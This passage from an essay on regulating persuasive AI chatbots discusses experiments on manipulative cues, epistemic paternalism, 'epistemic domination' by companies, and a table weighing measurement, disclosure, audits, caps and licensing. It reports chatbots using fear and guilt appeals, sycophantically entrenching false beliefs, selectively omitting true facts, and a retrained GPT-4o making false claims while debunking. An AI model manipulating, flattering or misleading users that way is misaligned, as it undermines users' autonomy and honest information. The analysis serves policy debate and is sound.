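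An experiment suggests that banning obvious manipulation would leave most persuasive power intact. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear and guilt, in conversations about public policy. The cues appeared in 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies when the researchers told it to use them and 8.8% when they did not, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion. In the finance and health experiments, however, the manipulative instructions did increase some of the effects.

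Whether this is a problem depends on whether rational persuasion by a chatbot is harmless. Its defenders can say that people who change their minds after considering reasons have made their own decision. But people cannot properly evaluate a reason without a way to check the facts behind it, and they usually have no way to do so while talking to a chatbot.

Researchers also disagree about what makes manipulation harmful. Susser and colleagues object to it mainly because it threatens people's autonomy, their capacity to make their own choices. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a person can remain fully autonomous while being manipulated, so researchers have to show the loss of autonomy by experiment. If this is right, a law against manipulation needs evidence of manipulation's effects as well as a definition of it.

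#### Actors and uses

Governments could instead punish people who use persuasion to do harm. Fraud law already works this way, since cheating a pensioner out of their savings is a crime whether the fraudster uses a telephone or a chatbot. Such rules burden wrongdoers and leave a charity free to use the most persuasive model it can find.

Laws against misuse work best when the victim eventually notices the harm. A fraud victim finds money missing, but someone persuaded of a falsehood may never realise it. Misleading people is usually not a crime, and making it one would require courts to decide many disputes about what is true.

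#### Default disposition

A regulator might also focus on how chatbots behave when nobody has told them to persuade, as in most conversations. One way to test this is to remove the instruction to persuade from APE, as Chang and colleagues did. A fuller test would also include users who already hold false beliefs, to see whether the model entrenches those beliefs.

This approach works much better for sycophancy than a limit on persuasive capacity would, because a model can agree with people without being good at changing their minds. But it can't show how the model would behave if someone rewrote the system prompt. Regulators could adopt all four approaches and still not know how far a model could mislead people if its owner wanted it to.

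### Whether accurate persuasion can be objectionable

Even persuasion toward the truth may not be harmless, partly because people may not have consented to it. In most of the debunking experiments, people agreed to take part in research, but not to let a chatbot try to change their minds. Outside research, someone who asks a chatbot about the Moon landing has requested information and may not want the chatbot to try to change their beliefs.

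The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in a 1991 paper that *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Value* calls seminal. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* explains that the term applies when someone who controls communication substitutes their own judgment for the audience's to improve what the audience believes. For example, a judge in an American criminal trial may keep the defendant's past crimes from jurors who might give them too much weight. Goldman thought such control was sometimes desirable.

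A debunking chatbot acts like this judge if it leaves out true facts that seem to support the user's theory. The omission may help the user reach the right answer on that theory but leave them worse informed about something else. For instance, if the chatbot avoids mentioning the CIA's secret mind-control experiments when discussing chemtrails, the user learns less about what governments have really done.

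The chatbot interferes less than the judge, because its users can look elsewhere. But the judge has to follow public rules, and the lawyers know what the judge has excluded and can appeal. A company that decides what its chatbot leaves out faces no such checks, and its users may not know that anything is missing.

Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why improving someone's beliefs is valuable. It might contribute to their well-being, or it might be valuable in itself. A company that wants to debunk people's beliefs without asking them could appeal to well-being, but it would have to show that a believer in chemtrails is better off without the theory, even if they lose friends who share it. If it appealed instead to the value of true belief, it would have to explain why this outweighs the person's wish to work things out for themselves.

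A further objection is that people should be right for good reasons. *Free Speech and Justified True Belief*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that prosecutors may not trick a jury into convicting even a guilty defendant. By this standard, the retrained GPT-4o wronged some people even when its debunking moved them toward the truth, because about one in eight of its claims was false.

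*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that steering people with AI, even to help them, could undermine their autonomy and the decentralised way in which societies find the truth. A million people who consult different friends and books will make different mistakes and can often correct one another, but they are more likely to share the same mistakes if they all consult the same three chatbots.

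Companies can answer some of these objections. They can tell users when a chatbot is trying to change their minds. *Just the Facts* found that telling users this did not clearly weaken debunking. Companies can also have the chatbot present the best evidence on the other side and stop if the user wants to. Refusing to correct false beliefs also has drawbacks, especially when someone has asked whether a claim is true. But even if chatbots are open with users in these ways, a few companies still decide what their chatbots treat as true.

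### A truthful chatbot whose owner has a change of mind

Imagine an extremely persuasive chatbot that argues only for answers its company considers settled. For ten years those answers are all correct, and hundreds of millions of people come to rely on them. Then the company's directors change one, perhaps because they sincerely misread new research or because a government threatened to exclude the company from a profitable market. The chatbot is as knowledgeable and polite as before, but it now persuades people of something false.

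In *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Keith Harris offers a reason to think that more than the direction of persuasion matters. He uses "epistemic domination" for a relationship in which one party can control the evidence available to another, but not the other way round. Having this capacity is enough, whether or not anyone uses it. On this account, the company dominated its users throughout the ten good years, whereas if only direction mattered, nothing was wrong until the directors changed the answer.

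Harris does not think domination is always bad. Parents and teachers have this kind of power and often use it well. Domination also comes in degrees, and a famous broadcaster has less of it when people can easily change channels. He notes that heavy-handed control tends to make people suspicious and lead them to look for other information. The imaginary company would avoid this problem because each user would see only a helpful answer in a private conversation.

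The chatbot's good record would make the change more dangerous. Jones and colleagues found that people who could see the correct answers followed a chatbot more readily if its earlier advice had been right. After ten years of correct answers, few of the company's users would think they needed a second opinion.

A trustworthy chatbot has to be able to change its answers, which rules out making the list permanent as a safeguard. A chatbot whose list was fixed in the summer of 1972 might have gone on denying the Watergate conspiracy. Scientists also change their minds for good reasons.

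Another option would be to make the chatbot less persuasive, which would reduce both the harm it did after the change and the good it did in the ten years before. It would not make the directors more careful about what went on the list.

As a third safeguard, the company could publish the list, give reasons for every change and let auditors check that the chatbot followed the list. Critics would then have a chance to correct honest mistakes, and corrupt decisions would be harder to hide. Rival chatbots would also help, because users could compare answers. However, Harris warns that when several parties compete to control the evidence, people may be unsure whom to trust.

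The thought experiment therefore gives a reason to govern the company before it misleads anyone. Because the problem is that nobody can check how the company uses its power, this is an argument for accountability rather than a weaker chatbot. A limit on persuasive capacity would make more sense if a reversal could do irreparable damage before anyone noticed, for example in the last two days before an election. Publishing the change afterwards would then be too late. Whether such a case is realistic depends on the premise about grave harm.

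### Which measures the argument supports

The table separates three light measures from two heavy ones and gives what has to be true for each to make sense.

| Measure | What it would involve | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Testing how far a model can move beliefs in either direction, including with hostile prompts | Capacity is largely independent of direction |
| Disclosure | Reporting the results, telling users about persuasive aims and recording changes to prompts and models | Someone can reverse the direction unseen, and listeners cannot tell |
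| Access for auditors | A legal right to inspect those records and test the model | The same, and companies cannot be relied on to report their own changes |
| Capability caps | Forbidding the release of models above a set level of persuasiveness | All five premises, and a test that predicts harm |
| Licensing | Requiring official permission to develop or offer highly persuasive models | All five premises, and control over who can obtain such models |

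A reasonable possibility of grave harm is enough to justify the light measures, because they impose relatively little burden and do not restrict debunking. Still, good tests need thousands of participants, and publishing the most effective prompts would help people who wanted to misuse them. Companies could publish the results and share the details only with auditors.

Caps on persuasiveness need much more evidence. A regulator would have to set a threshold, but persuasiveness varies with the subject and the audience. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, and that results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States. So one model could exceed the limit on investment advice and fall well below it on health. The regulator would also have to show that the cap prevented more harm than it caused by making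 models worse at explaining and debunking, and nobody can currently show that.

Licensing works best when only a few companies can make the product, but persuasive open-weight models already exist. Licensing could also worsen the problem of a few companies deciding what is true, since small developers and charities would find a licence harder to get than large companies would. And a government with the power to withdraw a licence could pressure a company to change what its chatbot argued.

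The restriction on optimising models for persuasion falls between the light and heavy measures. It is less burdensome than a general cap because it doesn't affect ordinary models. The case for it is strongest for models that developers plan to release for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them later.
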